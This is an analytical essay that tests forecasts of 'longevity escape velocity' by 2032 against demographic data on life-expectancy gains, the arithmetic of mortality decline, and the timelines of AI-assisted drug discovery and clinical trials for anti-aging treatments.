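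Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a more detailed argument in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He thought this might double the human lifespan to about 150, since life expectancy had nearly doubled during the 20th century. People might then live long enough to reach escape velocity, though he added that there was no guarantee biology would allow it. Amodei, like de Grey, therefore places escape velocity after a very large gain in lifespan. Even if powerful AI had arrived at the start of 2026, his five to ten years would end between 2031 and 2036.

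Peter Diamandis is closer to Kurzweil on timing. According to the New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025), he told 200 doctors and scientists that the wish for limitless life would begin to come true in the coming decade. He has also advised people to avoid dying "from something stupid" before 2030. But Diamandis calls Kurzweil his mentor and founded Singularity University with him, so his estimate is not independent of Kurzweil's.

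Elon Musk says that aging is very solvable because the whole body ages together. He notes that nobody has an old left arm and a young right one, and infers that a program controls aging and that scientists could change it. But a person's arms also share the same blood supply and years of wear, which could explain why they age together. Other parts of the body age at different speeds. A woman's ovaries, for example, stop working decades before most of her other organs.

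Even enthusiasts for longer life can be cautious about AI's present abilities. Bryan Johnson, a technology entrepreneur known for fighting his own aging, has said AI could help ensure that no disease is presumed incurable. But *Longevity meets AI* (Fried and Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying in October, "I would never trust my health to an AI."

Some of the scientists most sympathetic to the goal expect it later than Kurzweil does. Switzer's *Legendary futurist predicts the ‘end of ageing’* reports that de Grey now gives about even odds of escape velocity by the mid-to-late 2030s, and that the Harvard geneticist George Church has suggested 2050.

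## The demographers' case against an end to aging by 2032

Demographers have found that recent gains in life expectancy in the longest-lived countries have mostly been between one and three months a year, below Kurzweil's figure of four or five months. In most of these countries, the gains used to be larger.

### How life expectancy works

Life expectancy at birth is how long a group of babies would live on average if the death rates of a single year never changed, so it is not a forecast. For example, the male table in the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Abridged Life Tables for Japan, 2024* starts with 100,000 newborn boys. At 2024 death rates, 182 of them die before their first birthday and another 25 before their second. The ministry continues until nobody is left, then adds up all the years the boys have lived and gets 8,109,222. Dividing by 100,000 gives a life expectancy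 of 81.09 years.

Preventing a baby's death adds about 80 years of life, while preventing an 85-year-old's death adds only a few. Life expectancy therefore rose quickly when many people still died young. In the United States, life expectancy at birth rose from 49.2 years in 1900 to 77.9 in 2007, according to *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011*, but life expectancy at 65 rose much more slowly.

Rich countries have almost used up this source of gains. If none of the 100,000 Japanese boys died in their first year, life expectancy would rise by less than two months. In the American Federation for Aging Research webinar *How Realistic is a 100 year life*, the economist Andrew Scott compared life expectancy to a telescope. The segments for childhood and middle age are nearly fully extended, so any further length has to come from the last ones. *A Bayesian Model of Later Life Mortality Trends and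 Implications for Longevity* (Ashwin and Scott, 2025) found that falling death rates in later life account for more than 80% of the gains in high-income countries since 1968.

### The yearly gain so far

Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher (2020) report in *Demographic Perspectives on the Rise of Longevity* that the world record for women's life expectancy rose from 46 years in Sweden in 1840 to just over 87 in Japan in 2016. That rise averages close to the three months a year that Bostrom reported, but gains in individual countries were much less even. In *The slowing pace of life expectancy gains since 1950*, Cardona and Bishai (2018) found that the typical gain in countries where life expectancy had already reached 71 halved between the 1950s and the 2000s.

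Japanese women have had the highest life expectancy in the world for 41 years in a row. It was 53.96 years in 1947, according to *Life Expectancy in Japan Rises for the First Time in Three Years*, and almost 86.5 in 2009, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Japanese women extend life expectancy to new high*. Sixteen years later it had reached only 87.33, according to The Star's *Women top last year’s global life expectancy rankings* (2026).

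The most detailed recent figures come from *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026), which covers 450 regions in 13 Western European countries from 1992 to 2019.

| Population | Period | Months gained per year |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the record-holding country | 1840–2016 | 2.8 |
| Countries with a life expectancy of 71 or more | 1950s | 5.8 |
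| Countries with a life expectancy of 71 or more | 2000s | 2.9 |
| Japanese women | 1947–2009 | 6.3 |
| Japanese women | 2009–2025 | 0.7 |
| Western European men | 1992–1999 | 3.3 |
| Western European men | 2010–2019 | 2.1 |
| Western European women | 1992–1999 | 2.4 |
| Western European women | 2010–2019 | 1.3 |

Only two rows exceed Kurzweil's four months, and both include the years soon after the Second World War. COVID-19 explains part of the slowdown in Japan, where life expectancy fell in 2021 and 2022, but the European figures end before the pandemic. Life expectancy at birth also includes gains from preventing early deaths, so the table overstates progress against aging, in Kurzweil's favor.

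The regions with the highest life expectancy offer a rough test of Kurzweil's narrower claim about people who are diligent about their health. In the region with the highest male life expectancy each year, the yearly gain rose from 64 days in the 1990s to 96 in the 2010s, which is the strongest support for his claim in the European data. But the gain grew by only about 2% a year, and it would have to grow by 17% a year to meet his date. For women, the gain in the leading region fell from 56 days a year to 48.

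### Two studies of the slowdown

S. Jay Olshansky of the University of Illinois at Chicago has argued since 1990 that gains in life expectancy must slow. In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), he and three colleagues studied the period from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries where people live longest, along with Hong Kong and the United States. They defined radical life extension as a gain in life expectancy of 0.3 years, or about three and a half months, per year.

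*Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on the longevity site Lifespan.io, summarizes the results. Gains had slowed markedly since 1990, and the researchers concluded that no developed country had achieved radical life extension since the late 20th century. On average, they gave girls born recently a 5.1% chance of reaching 100 and boys 1.8%. Even in Hong Kong, the figures were only 12.8% and 4.4%. Kurzweil's four months exceeds the rate that Olshansky's team called radical, so their data contradict his claim about the present as much as his forecast.

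A life table for one calendar year combines the death rates of many generations. In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) instead estimated how long each generation will live in 23 rich countries. They had nearly complete records for people born up to 1938, and used six methods to forecast the remaining death rates for those born between 1939 and 2000.

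In the leading countries, people born in each year from 1900 to 1938 lived an average of 0.46 years (about five and a half months) longer than those born the year before. (Gains between generations are larger than gains between calendar years because a baby also benefits from progress made later in its life.) For people born after 1938, the six methods forecast gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year. At the old pace, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average, but in the forecasts no generation born by 2000 reaches that average.

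Forecasting methods of this kind have been too pessimistic before. When Andrade and colleagues applied five of them to people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans they already knew, some of the forecasts were too low. For the leading countries, this bias could explain 13% to 79% of the predicted shortfall, depending on the method. They also tried doubling the future decline in death rates. In Switzerland, this raised the average gain from 0.20 to 0.32 years per generation, still well below the old pace.

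Children under five account for 54% of the slowdown in the Swiss figures and people over 60 for only 5%, so the study gives little reason to think that progress against deaths in old age is about to stop. It also doesn't test Kurzweil's scenario, in which death rates among the old would have to fall several times faster than they do now, not twice as fast. Andrade and colleagues acknowledge that a medical breakthrough could make their forecasts wrong.

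### Demographers who expect larger gains

Other demographers think the pessimists are repeating an old mistake. Experts have proposed limits to life expectancy many times, and populations have kept passing them. In the 1960s, many believed progress was over because medicine had nearly eliminated deaths from infectious disease in rich countries, but deaths from heart disease then fell sharply. Bonnet and colleagues think advances against cancer and dementia could have a similar effect. They point out that life expectancy is still rising steadily in the leading regions, and that the slowdown is mostly in regions that were already behind. Their study is less opposed to the one with Andrade than it may seem, since Carlo Giovanni Camarda worked on both.

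In their reply to Olshansky, *Optimistic versus pessimistic scenarios for future life expectancy*, Jdanov and Jasilionis (2024) also point to the leading regions. Olshansky recalls in *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished* that in 1990 he estimated life expectancy would level off at about 88 for women and 82 for men. It has since reached 82.52 for Swedish men and 82.4 for Swiss men, both above his limit for men.

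Vaupel and colleagues calculated that if life expectancy keeps rising by two years per decade, half of the Japanese children born in 2015 will reach 108. Ashwin and Scott found no sign of an approaching limit. Their central forecast has life expectancy in the leading country rising by 1.94 years per decade until 2050, though they expect the average high-income country to gain only about 1.1.

Demographers therefore disagree mostly about whether life expectancy will rise by one year per decade or by two to two and a half, while Kurzweil's forecast requires a rise of ten. Vaupel and colleagues do mention a third group, "futurologists" who expect biomedical breakthroughs to speed up the rise, and say that a few experts are open to this view.

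### How fast death rates would have to fall

If an adult's yearly risk of death doubles every eight years of age, being one year older multiplies the risk by 2^(1/8), or about 1.09. To keep a person's risk the same from one birthday to the next, medicine has to lower the death rate at every age by about 8.3% a year (1 − 1/1.09), a little less than the 10% in de Grey's example.

Eight years is a slightly generous assumption. *The rate by which mortality increase with age is the same* (Ebeling, Rau and colleagues, 2021) gives a doubling time of six to seven years, so death rates would have to fall by 9% to 11% a year.

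The same reasoning converts any steady fall in death rates into a gain in life expectancy. If rates at all ages fall by a fraction f, the gain in years is roughly:

8 × log₂(1 / (1 − f))

If mortality falls by 1.5% a year, life expectancy rises by about two months a year. Kurzweil's figure of four months a year would require mortality to fall by about 2.8% a year. Bonnet and colleagues measured the declines in Western Europe as average yearly changes in the chance of dying within each age range.

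| Age range | Men, 1992–2019 | Men, 2010–2019 | Women, 1992–2019 | Women, 2010–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35–54 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| 55–74 | 1.8% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 75–84 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Needed for escape velocity | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

These figures are chances of dying over ten or twenty years, and the yearly risks fell slightly faster. Even so, the decline didn't reach 2.8% for any age range in any of the three decades. To reach escape velocity, progress would have to be about six times as fast as in the 2010s at ages 75 to 84, and about twelve times as fast for women aged 55 to 74.

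Long-run data from other countries support the same conclusion. Vaupel and colleagues found that between 1966 and 2016, the age at which people in France, Japan, Sweden and the United States faced a given risk of death rose by about ten years. A 70-year-old French woman in 2016, for example, had the same risk as a 59-year-old in 1966. At escape velocity, that age would have risen by 50 years, and the 70-year-old would have had the same risk as a 20-year-old in 1966.

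The pace would also have to continue indefinitely. Death rates would fall to half of today's after eight years, an eighth after 24 years, and about a thousandth after 80 years. Each halving would probably be harder than the last, because medicine would deal with the most treatable causes of death first.

Ending deaths from aging means cutting death rates in old age to the level seen in healthy 30-year-olds, a fall of about fiftyfold at age 80 and about 120-fold at 90. The table shows how long the fiftyfold fall would take at different speeds.

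| Yearly fall in the death rate at age 80 | Time to fall fiftyfold |
|---|---|
| 1.4%, as at ages 75–84 in the 2010s | About 280 years |
| 8.3%, escape velocity | 45 years |
| 26% | 13 years, from 2026 to 2039 |
| 48% | Six years, from 2026 to 2032 |

Kurzweil writes in his book that medicine will largely overcome aging by the end of the 2030s, which corresponds to the third row. For people to stop dying of aging in 2032, the death rate among 80-year-olds would have to nearly halve every year from now on.

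The risk of death can stop rising with age and still be very high. Vaupel and colleagues cite evidence that the yearly risk levels off at around 50% after about age 105 in Italy and after age 110 in a group of countries.

### Why curing one disease adds little

In 1990, Olshansky and his colleagues used American data to estimate how much cures would raise life expectancy. By his account, curing cancer would add only about three years, and curing heart disease about four and a half. Curing all fatal diseases would raise life expectancy to about 90.

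The numbers are small because most people who avoid one disease of old age soon face another. If nobody died of cancer, a man who would have died of it at 80 would still have an 80-year-old's heart, arteries and brain. The formula above gives a similar answer. If cancer caused a quarter of deaths at every adult age, eliminating it would add 8 × log₂(4/3), or 3.3 years.

Such a gain also happens only once. To keep life expectancy rising by a year every year, medicine would need an advance as large as a complete cure for cancer about every three years.

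Ebeling and colleagues asked instead whether getting a serious disease makes people age faster. They followed Swedes born between 1927 and 1930. Men who had a heart attack at 70 later had the death rates of men about two and a half years older, and people with diabetes had those of people five or six years older. But their risk of death kept rising at the same rate per year of age as everyone else's. Long-term survivors of cancer gradually returned to almost normal death rates. This suggests that preventing a disease lowers a person's risk of death without slowing its rise with age, although a study of people who fell ill can't prove what a cure would do.

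Christensen (2023), in *BIODEMOGRAPHY OF AGING, CELEBRATING JAMES W. VAUPEL, PHD*, describes evidence from other primates for an "invariant rate of aging", meaning that life expectancy can keep rising but the rate at which the risk of death increases with age probably can't be slowed. If so, slowing that rate would be ruled out as a shortcut to escape velocity, but escape velocity itself would not be, because it needs death rates to keep falling at every age.

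### The reply that treatments for aging are different

Optimists accept most of these figures but deny that they are evidence about treatments for aging itself. Every past gain came from preventing early deaths or treating diseases one at a time. In *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, de Grey agrees that lifespans will rise by more than another decade only with fundamental breakthroughs against aging. He objects that Olshansky's paper calls such breakthroughs implausible in its title but gives no reason.

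De Grey is right that a trend in deaths from heart disease and cancer can't show whether a new kind of treatment will work. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, notes that drugs, restricted diets and genetic changes extend the maximum lifespan of animals, and that doctors have not yet used such methods against aging in people. Steven Austad, a biologist who studies aging, said in the AFAR webinar that a mouse used to be considered very old at two and a half years, and that researchers can now produce mice that live four and a half.

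Olshansky also thinks scientists can modify aging. He argues that they should try because treating one disease after another adds less and less to life expectancy. His paper says its limits are not "brick walls", so his disagreement with de Grey is mainly about what to expect before anyone has found a treatment for aging.

For the reply to support Kurzweil's date, however, a treatment has to work in people who are already old and be very powerful. Some of the methods that extend the lives of mice can't help old people because they require changing genes before birth. A treatment that halved the risk of death at every age would add about eight years to life expectancy. If it spread through the population over eight years, life expectancy would rise by about a year each year during that time, and then researchers would need another equally effective treatment to maintain that pace.

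The treatment would also have to reach most old people, not just a diligent minority, for a whole country to reach escape velocity. The history of medicine doesn't rule any of this out, but optimists who set that history aside need evidence from the treatments themselves to support the 2032 date.

Austad is optimistic about aging, but he expects a breakthrough against it around the middle of the century, much later than Kurzweil does. In 2000 he bet Olshansky that someone already alive would live to 150, and he says the 2024 study changed nothing about the bet. He has always thought that winning it would take such a breakthrough.

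## Whether AI can speed up medicine enough by 2032

If AGI arrives at the end of 2029, Kurzweil's dates leave about three years to find treatments for aging, test them in people and get them to patients. AI has already made the search for new drugs much faster, but testing them in people, which takes most of the development time, has sped up far less.

### From an idea to a treatment in wide use

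A drug project usually starts with a target, a protein that plays a part in a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, and the company tests the best candidate on cells and animals. Phase 1 trials check its safety in a small group, often of healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials look for a benefit in patients, and phase 3 trials try to confirm it in a much larger group. The whole process can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026).

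The table's figures for human trials and review come from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021), which covers 2011 to 2020. The figure for finding a molecule comes from *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, and the one for animal tests is a rough estimate.

| Step | Typical time | Share that succeed | What AI can shorten |
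|---|---|---|---|
| Target and molecule | 3–5 years | Varies widely | Most of it |
| Animal and laboratory safety tests | 1–2 years | Varies widely | Some tests, where a model can replace them |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% | Planning and recruitment |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% | Planning and recruitment |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% | Planning and recruitment |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% | Preparing and checking documents |
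| Wide use | Several years | Varies widely | Some of the work of setting up production |

Getting a drug from phase 1 to approval takes 10.5 years on average, and only about 8% of drugs that enter phase 1 are approved. Even if AI cut the earlier steps to a single day, a company would still face those 10.5 years.

Only part of the delay comes from waiting to see how patients' bodies respond. Companies also spend years writing trial plans, signing up hospitals, finding patients and analyzing results, and AI can help with all of that. But a trial that measures what happens to patients over a year still has to follow them for that long.

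### AI-designed drugs in trials

AI has shortened the early steps of drug development. One example is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, mostly in older people. Insilico used AI to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that this took about 18 months, from finding the target to choosing a candidate for further development. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* puts the out-of-pocket cost at about $150,000.

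A phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people found no serious safety problem. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the phase 2a trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks, on top of their usual medicines. Side effects included liver problems, diarrhea and low potassium.

The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that it rose by 98.4 mL in patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in those on placebo. The 98.4 mL is the treated group's own change, although some reviews give it as the gain over placebo. Doctors consider a change of about 80 mL large enough to matter to a patient.

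This result is promising, but the trial was very small, with only about 18 patients in each group. The trial's report in Nature Medicine gives 95% confidence intervals of 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the treated group and −116.1 to 75.6 mL for the placebo group. The ranges overlap, so the true benefit could be close to zero. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that develops over years.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9 that it had treated the first patient in what it calls the first phase 3 trial of a drug designed with generative AI. The company had chosen the molecule by early 2021. AI saved between one and a half and three and a half years at the start, but the drug then took five and a half years to reach phase 3. If the remaining steps take the average time, doctors will be able to prescribe it for one lung disease in the spring of 2031.

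Other AI-discovered drugs show a similar pattern. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) found that 80–90% of them succeeded in phase 1, well above the usual rate. About 40% succeeded in phase 2, which is not clearly better than normal, and that figure comes from only ten drugs. Bilodeau also warns that the early advantage may not last, citing a drug for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics found with AI but that never got past an early trial.

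The difference makes sense because phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves as intended in the body, and AI is good at designing such molecules. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the molecule's target helps patients, which depends on how well researchers understand the disease. If AI-discovered drugs kept succeeding at these rates, and succeeded at the usual rate in phase 3, about 18% would reach approval instead of 8%, which would be a large improvement, though most would still fail.

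General-purpose AI can now do some of the design work too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports that the models designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, some of the designs for each of the five targets appeared to bind. About one in nine designs did so, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). That is plenty, because a laboratory can make and test hundreds of proteins. As with AlphaFold's predictions, though, success at this stage doesn't show that a drug will help patients.

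### Making old cells younger

Partial reprogramming is the treatment closest to what Kurzweil has in mind. In 2006 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka found four genes that turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic one. The process changes the chemical marks that control which genes are active but leaves the DNA sequence the same. A cell that goes all the way back loses its specialized function and can form a tumor. In partial reprogramming, researchers try to stop the process early, so that a nerve cell, for example, works like a younger one but remains a nerve cell.

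Life Biosciences (2026) announced in January that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the first human trial of this method. The treatment, ER-100, uses a harmless virus to carry three of Yamanaka's genes into the eye, leaving out the one most closely linked to cancer. The genes are active only while the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline, so doctors can switch them off.

National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) describes a man in his early 70s with advanced glaucoma who received an injection in his left eye in April. The trial plans to enroll 18 people with either glaucoma or sudden damage to the optic nerve from poor blood flow, according to Clinical Trials Finder's *Evaluating ER-100 for Safety in People With Glaucoma*.

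Life Biosciences presented its first results in October. Its *Pipeline* reports on three glaucoma patients who received the lowest dose and took doxycycline for 56 days. None had a serious side effect. In two of them, at least 28% of the points in a visual field test improved by more than 4 decibels, meaning the patients could detect dimmer lights at those points. An independent safety board recommended tripling the dose for the next patients. Park (2026), in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*, fairly calls these results early signs.

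These results are too early to show that the treatment works. The trial had no untreated group, and everyone knew they were receiving the treatment. People often do better on visual field tests with practice, and damaged parts of the field give very different readings from one day to the next. The best evidence for rejuvenation still comes from animals. In rodents and monkeys, ER-100 restored a more normal pattern of chemical marks in damaged eye cells and improved their function.

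Even a clear success in the eye would leave the rest of the body untreated. The eye is small and enclosed, and one injection reaches the cells that need treatment. Life Biosciences says it is developing delivery systems for other organs, and it has tested the method against liver disease in mice. An 80-year-old would need treatment in the heart, blood vessels, brain, kidneys and immune system, with very few cells reverting too far.

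AI may improve the proteins that the genes encode. oskarpearson reports in *OpenAI and Retro Biosciences Develop AI Model That Achieves 50x Improvement* that AI-redesigned proteins raised markers of reprogramming in laboratory dishes more than 50-fold over the natural versions. This could make treatment more efficient, but stronger reprogramming also makes it easier to reprogram cells too far.

### Drugs aimed at aging itself

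Drugs that act on the biology of aging have a longer record in people, and it is mostly disappointing. RTB101 blocks part of the same system in cells as rapamycin, a transplant drug that reliably extends the lives of mice. In a phase 2b trial of 652 older people, about 30% fewer of those on the best dose caught a confirmed respiratory infection. The company, resTORbio, then ran a phase 3 trial in about 1,000 people and found no benefit against respiratory illness in 2019. (The phase 3 trial counted symptoms instead of confirmed infections, which may explain part of the difference.)

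Senescent cells have stopped dividing and release substances that inflame nearby tissue. Clearing them makes old mice healthier. Unity Biotechnology tried to clear them in people with its drug UBX0101, but in 2020 the drug relieved knee pain no better than a placebo in a trial of 183 people with arthritis.

Rapamycin itself has done slightly better. In the PEARL trial, reported in 2025, healthy people aged 50 to 85 took rapamycin or a placebo weekly for 48 weeks, and 114 finished. The drug did not reduce fat around the organs, which was the main outcome. Women on the higher dose gained some muscle and reported less pain, but when a trial measures many outcomes, a few will usually improve by chance.

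None of these trials was designed to show whether people live longer. The best-known proposal that comes close is TAME, which would give the diabetes drug metformin or a placebo to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years. Researchers would count deaths and new cases of cancer, heart disease and dementia. Nir Barzilai and colleagues proposed the trial in 2015 and had still not raised its full cost ten years later. If it began in January 2027, it would end after 2032.

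### How to show that a treatment slows aging

Researchers can sometimes show within a year, rather than decades, that a treatment saves lives. Suppose that 2,400 people aged 80 join a trial, and half get a treatment that halves their risk of death, which is normally about 5% a year. Within a year, about 60 people would die in the untreated half and 30 in the treated half. Chance alone would very rarely produce so large a difference.

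Weak treatments take much longer to test. To detect a 10% fall in the risk of death just as reliably, researchers would need about 3,800 deaths, or roughly 20,000 people aged 80 followed for four years. Trials in younger people also have to be large, even when the treatment is powerful. At 50 the risk of death is only about 0.4% a year, so a one-year trial of a treatment that halves it would need almost 30,000 people.

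This is why researchers want a marker of biological age that responds within months. The best-known markers are epigenetic clocks, which estimate a person's age from chemical marks on DNA. Some newer versions estimate how fast a person is aging or how likely they are to die. They predict illness and death fairly well in large groups, but a treatment that lowers the reading may not lengthen anyone's life.

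Different clocks can also give different results. In the CALERIE trial, 220 people without obesity either cut calories by about 12% on average for two years or ate as usual. Waziry and colleagues (2023) found that cutting calories slowed aging by 2–3% according to one clock but made no significant difference on two others. Readings can also change quickly. Poganik and colleagues (2023) found that the biological age of older patients rose within a day of emergency hip surgery and returned to normal within about a week, so the rise presumably didn't reflect several years of actual aging.

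Insilico Medicine's *《自然•生物技术》：英矽智能AI创新药Rentosertib展现抗衰潜力* reports that six aging clocks all showed a reversal of biological age in patients in a trial of its drug rentosertib. Agreement among six clocks is stronger evidence than a good result on one. But the patients had a serious lung disease, and a drug that reduces scarring could make their blood look younger without slowing aging elsewhere. To show that the drug slows aging, the company would have to repeat the test in healthy older people and follow them to see whether they got sick less often.

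A drug can improve a marker of health and still harm patients. Torcetrapib raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, by 72% and lowered the harmful kind by 25%. But in a trial of about 15,000 people, 93 of those taking it died, compared with 59 of the others, and Pfizer abandoned it in 2006. Regulators approve some drugs based on a marker, such as blood pressure, after many trials have linked changes in it to changes in illness. They have not yet approved any drug because it lowers biological age.

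### What digital trials can replace

Kurzweil expects simulations to produce much of the evidence that now comes from trials. Regulators already accept simulated evidence in a few areas. In 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator of 300 virtual people with type 1 diabetes in place of animal tests of automatic insulin systems. Kurzweil wears a device of this general kind.

The simulator works because scientists understand how glucose and insulin affect each other, can measure both every few minutes and can check a prediction the same day. The FDA also lets models of how the body absorbs and clears a drug replace some human studies of drug interactions. In 2022, Congress ended the requirement to test new drugs on animals before people, which gave drug developers more freedom to use simulations and lab-grown tissue.

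European regulators have endorsed a method from the company Unlearn.AI that uses a "digital twin" of each patient. A model trained on past trials predicts how the patient would do on a placebo. Comparing the prediction with the real outcome removes some of the random variation, so the trial needs fewer patients in its placebo group, though it still has to give the new drug to real people.

A model can predict the placebo result because thousands of people have already taken placebos, but a new kind of aging treatment has no such record. A simulator could instead calculate the outcome from basic biology, but it would need to describe how thousands of kinds of molecules interact in every organ, and many of those interactions are unknown.

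### A timetable for treatments that start trials in 2027

Companies will start human trials of many drugs around 2027. Insilico Medicine, for instance, first gave its drug ISM9528 to a person in December 2026, and the company's *英矽智能完成ISM9528首次人体临床给药* (2026) reports that its founder was among the healthy volunteers. On the average schedule, a drug that enters trials in January 2027 reaches approval in mid-2037.

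A much faster schedule is possible if the treatment is extremely effective and governments treat aging as an emergency. The accelerated columns below assume a combined phase 1 and 2 trial lasting one year. Phase 3 then takes six months to recruit 2,400 people aged 80 and follows them for a year. Regulatory review takes three months, and supplying most old people takes another two years. COVID-19 vaccines were distributed faster than that, reaching more than half the world's population within about a year. In the last column, AGI arrives at the end of 2029 and takes a year to find a treatment and test it on animals.

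| Step finished | Normal, trials start January 2027 | Accelerated, trials start January 2027 | Accelerated, AGI at the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal tests | Before 2027 | Before 2027 | End of 2030 |
| Phase 2 | Late 2032 | End of 2027 | End of 2031 |
| Phase 3 | Early 2036 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |
| Approval | Mid-2037 | Autumn 2029 | Autumn 2033 |
| Wide use | About 2042 | Autumn 2031 | Autumn 2035 |

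Only under the middle schedule would a treatment be in wide use before 2032. That schedule assumes that a treatment that halves the death rate of 80-year-olds is ready for human trials now, before AGI exists, and nobody has announced one. If AGI comes at Kurzweil's 2029 deadline, even a treatment that works the first time will arrive too late.

An earlier AGI would improve Kurzweil's chances. If it came at the end of 2027, the same accelerated schedule would lead to approval in autumn 2031 and wide use in 2033. Kurzweil says the most diligent people will benefit first, so his date for them would be just about possible. But every step would have to succeed at the first attempt. At the usual 8% success rate, ten independent candidates would have a 56% chance of producing at least one approved drug. The chance would be lower if the treatments relied on the same theory of aging, because they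 would tend to fail together.

The entrepreneur Bryan Johnson allows much more time than Kurzweil does. Fried and Mills report that he thinks he could see AI slow or reverse his aging if he lives another 30 years.

### Whether AGI could break these limits

Dario Amodei gives the best argument for a faster schedule in his 2024 essay. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients and a long time to detect the benefit. In his view, a far more capable AI would find treatments with large effects, which trials could confirm quickly. The example of the 2,400 people supports him. So does the Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine, which was so effective that a trial of about 43,000 people showed its benefit in under four months, after 170 infections.

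AGI could also choose better drug targets, which would help in phase 2, where drugs most often fail. Minikel and colleagues (2024) found that drugs whose targets have support from human genetics are 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials as those without it. AGI might find much more in the genetic data than researchers have. It could also run thousands of projects at once, so the low success rate of each would matter less.

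Some treatments could skip most of the wait. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a deadly liver disorder using a gene-editing therapy that a team had designed just for him in about six months. AGI might also find a combination of drugs already on sale that slows aging, which doctors could prescribe at once. Semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, lowered deaths from all causes by 19% over about three years in a trial of 17,604 people with heart disease who were overweight or obese. If it did the same for every adult, life expectancy would rise by about 2.4 years.

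Escape velocity, however, would use up that one-time gain in less than two and a half years. The vaccine is also a poor guide to aging, because it had to stop one virus that infected thousands of people every day, and its makers already knew which protein to target from years of research on related viruses. The baby's parents and doctors had good reason to accept a large unknown risk because he would probably have died or suffered severe brain damage without treatment, but a healthy 60-year-old has much more to lose.

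Delayed harm is the hardest limit for AGI to remove. Around 2000, doctors in Paris and London used gene therapy to help 20 children born without a working immune system live normal lives. Roughly two to six years later, five of them developed leukemia because the virus that delivered the gene had inserted itself into their DNA and switched on nearby cancer genes. A one-year trial would have missed every case. ER-100 uses a different virus that rarely inserts itself into DNA, but reprogramming has its own cancer risk, and Veeva lists up to five years of follow-up for patients in the ER-100 trial. AGI might predict such harms from the biology, but doctors would still need years to check whether its predictions were right.
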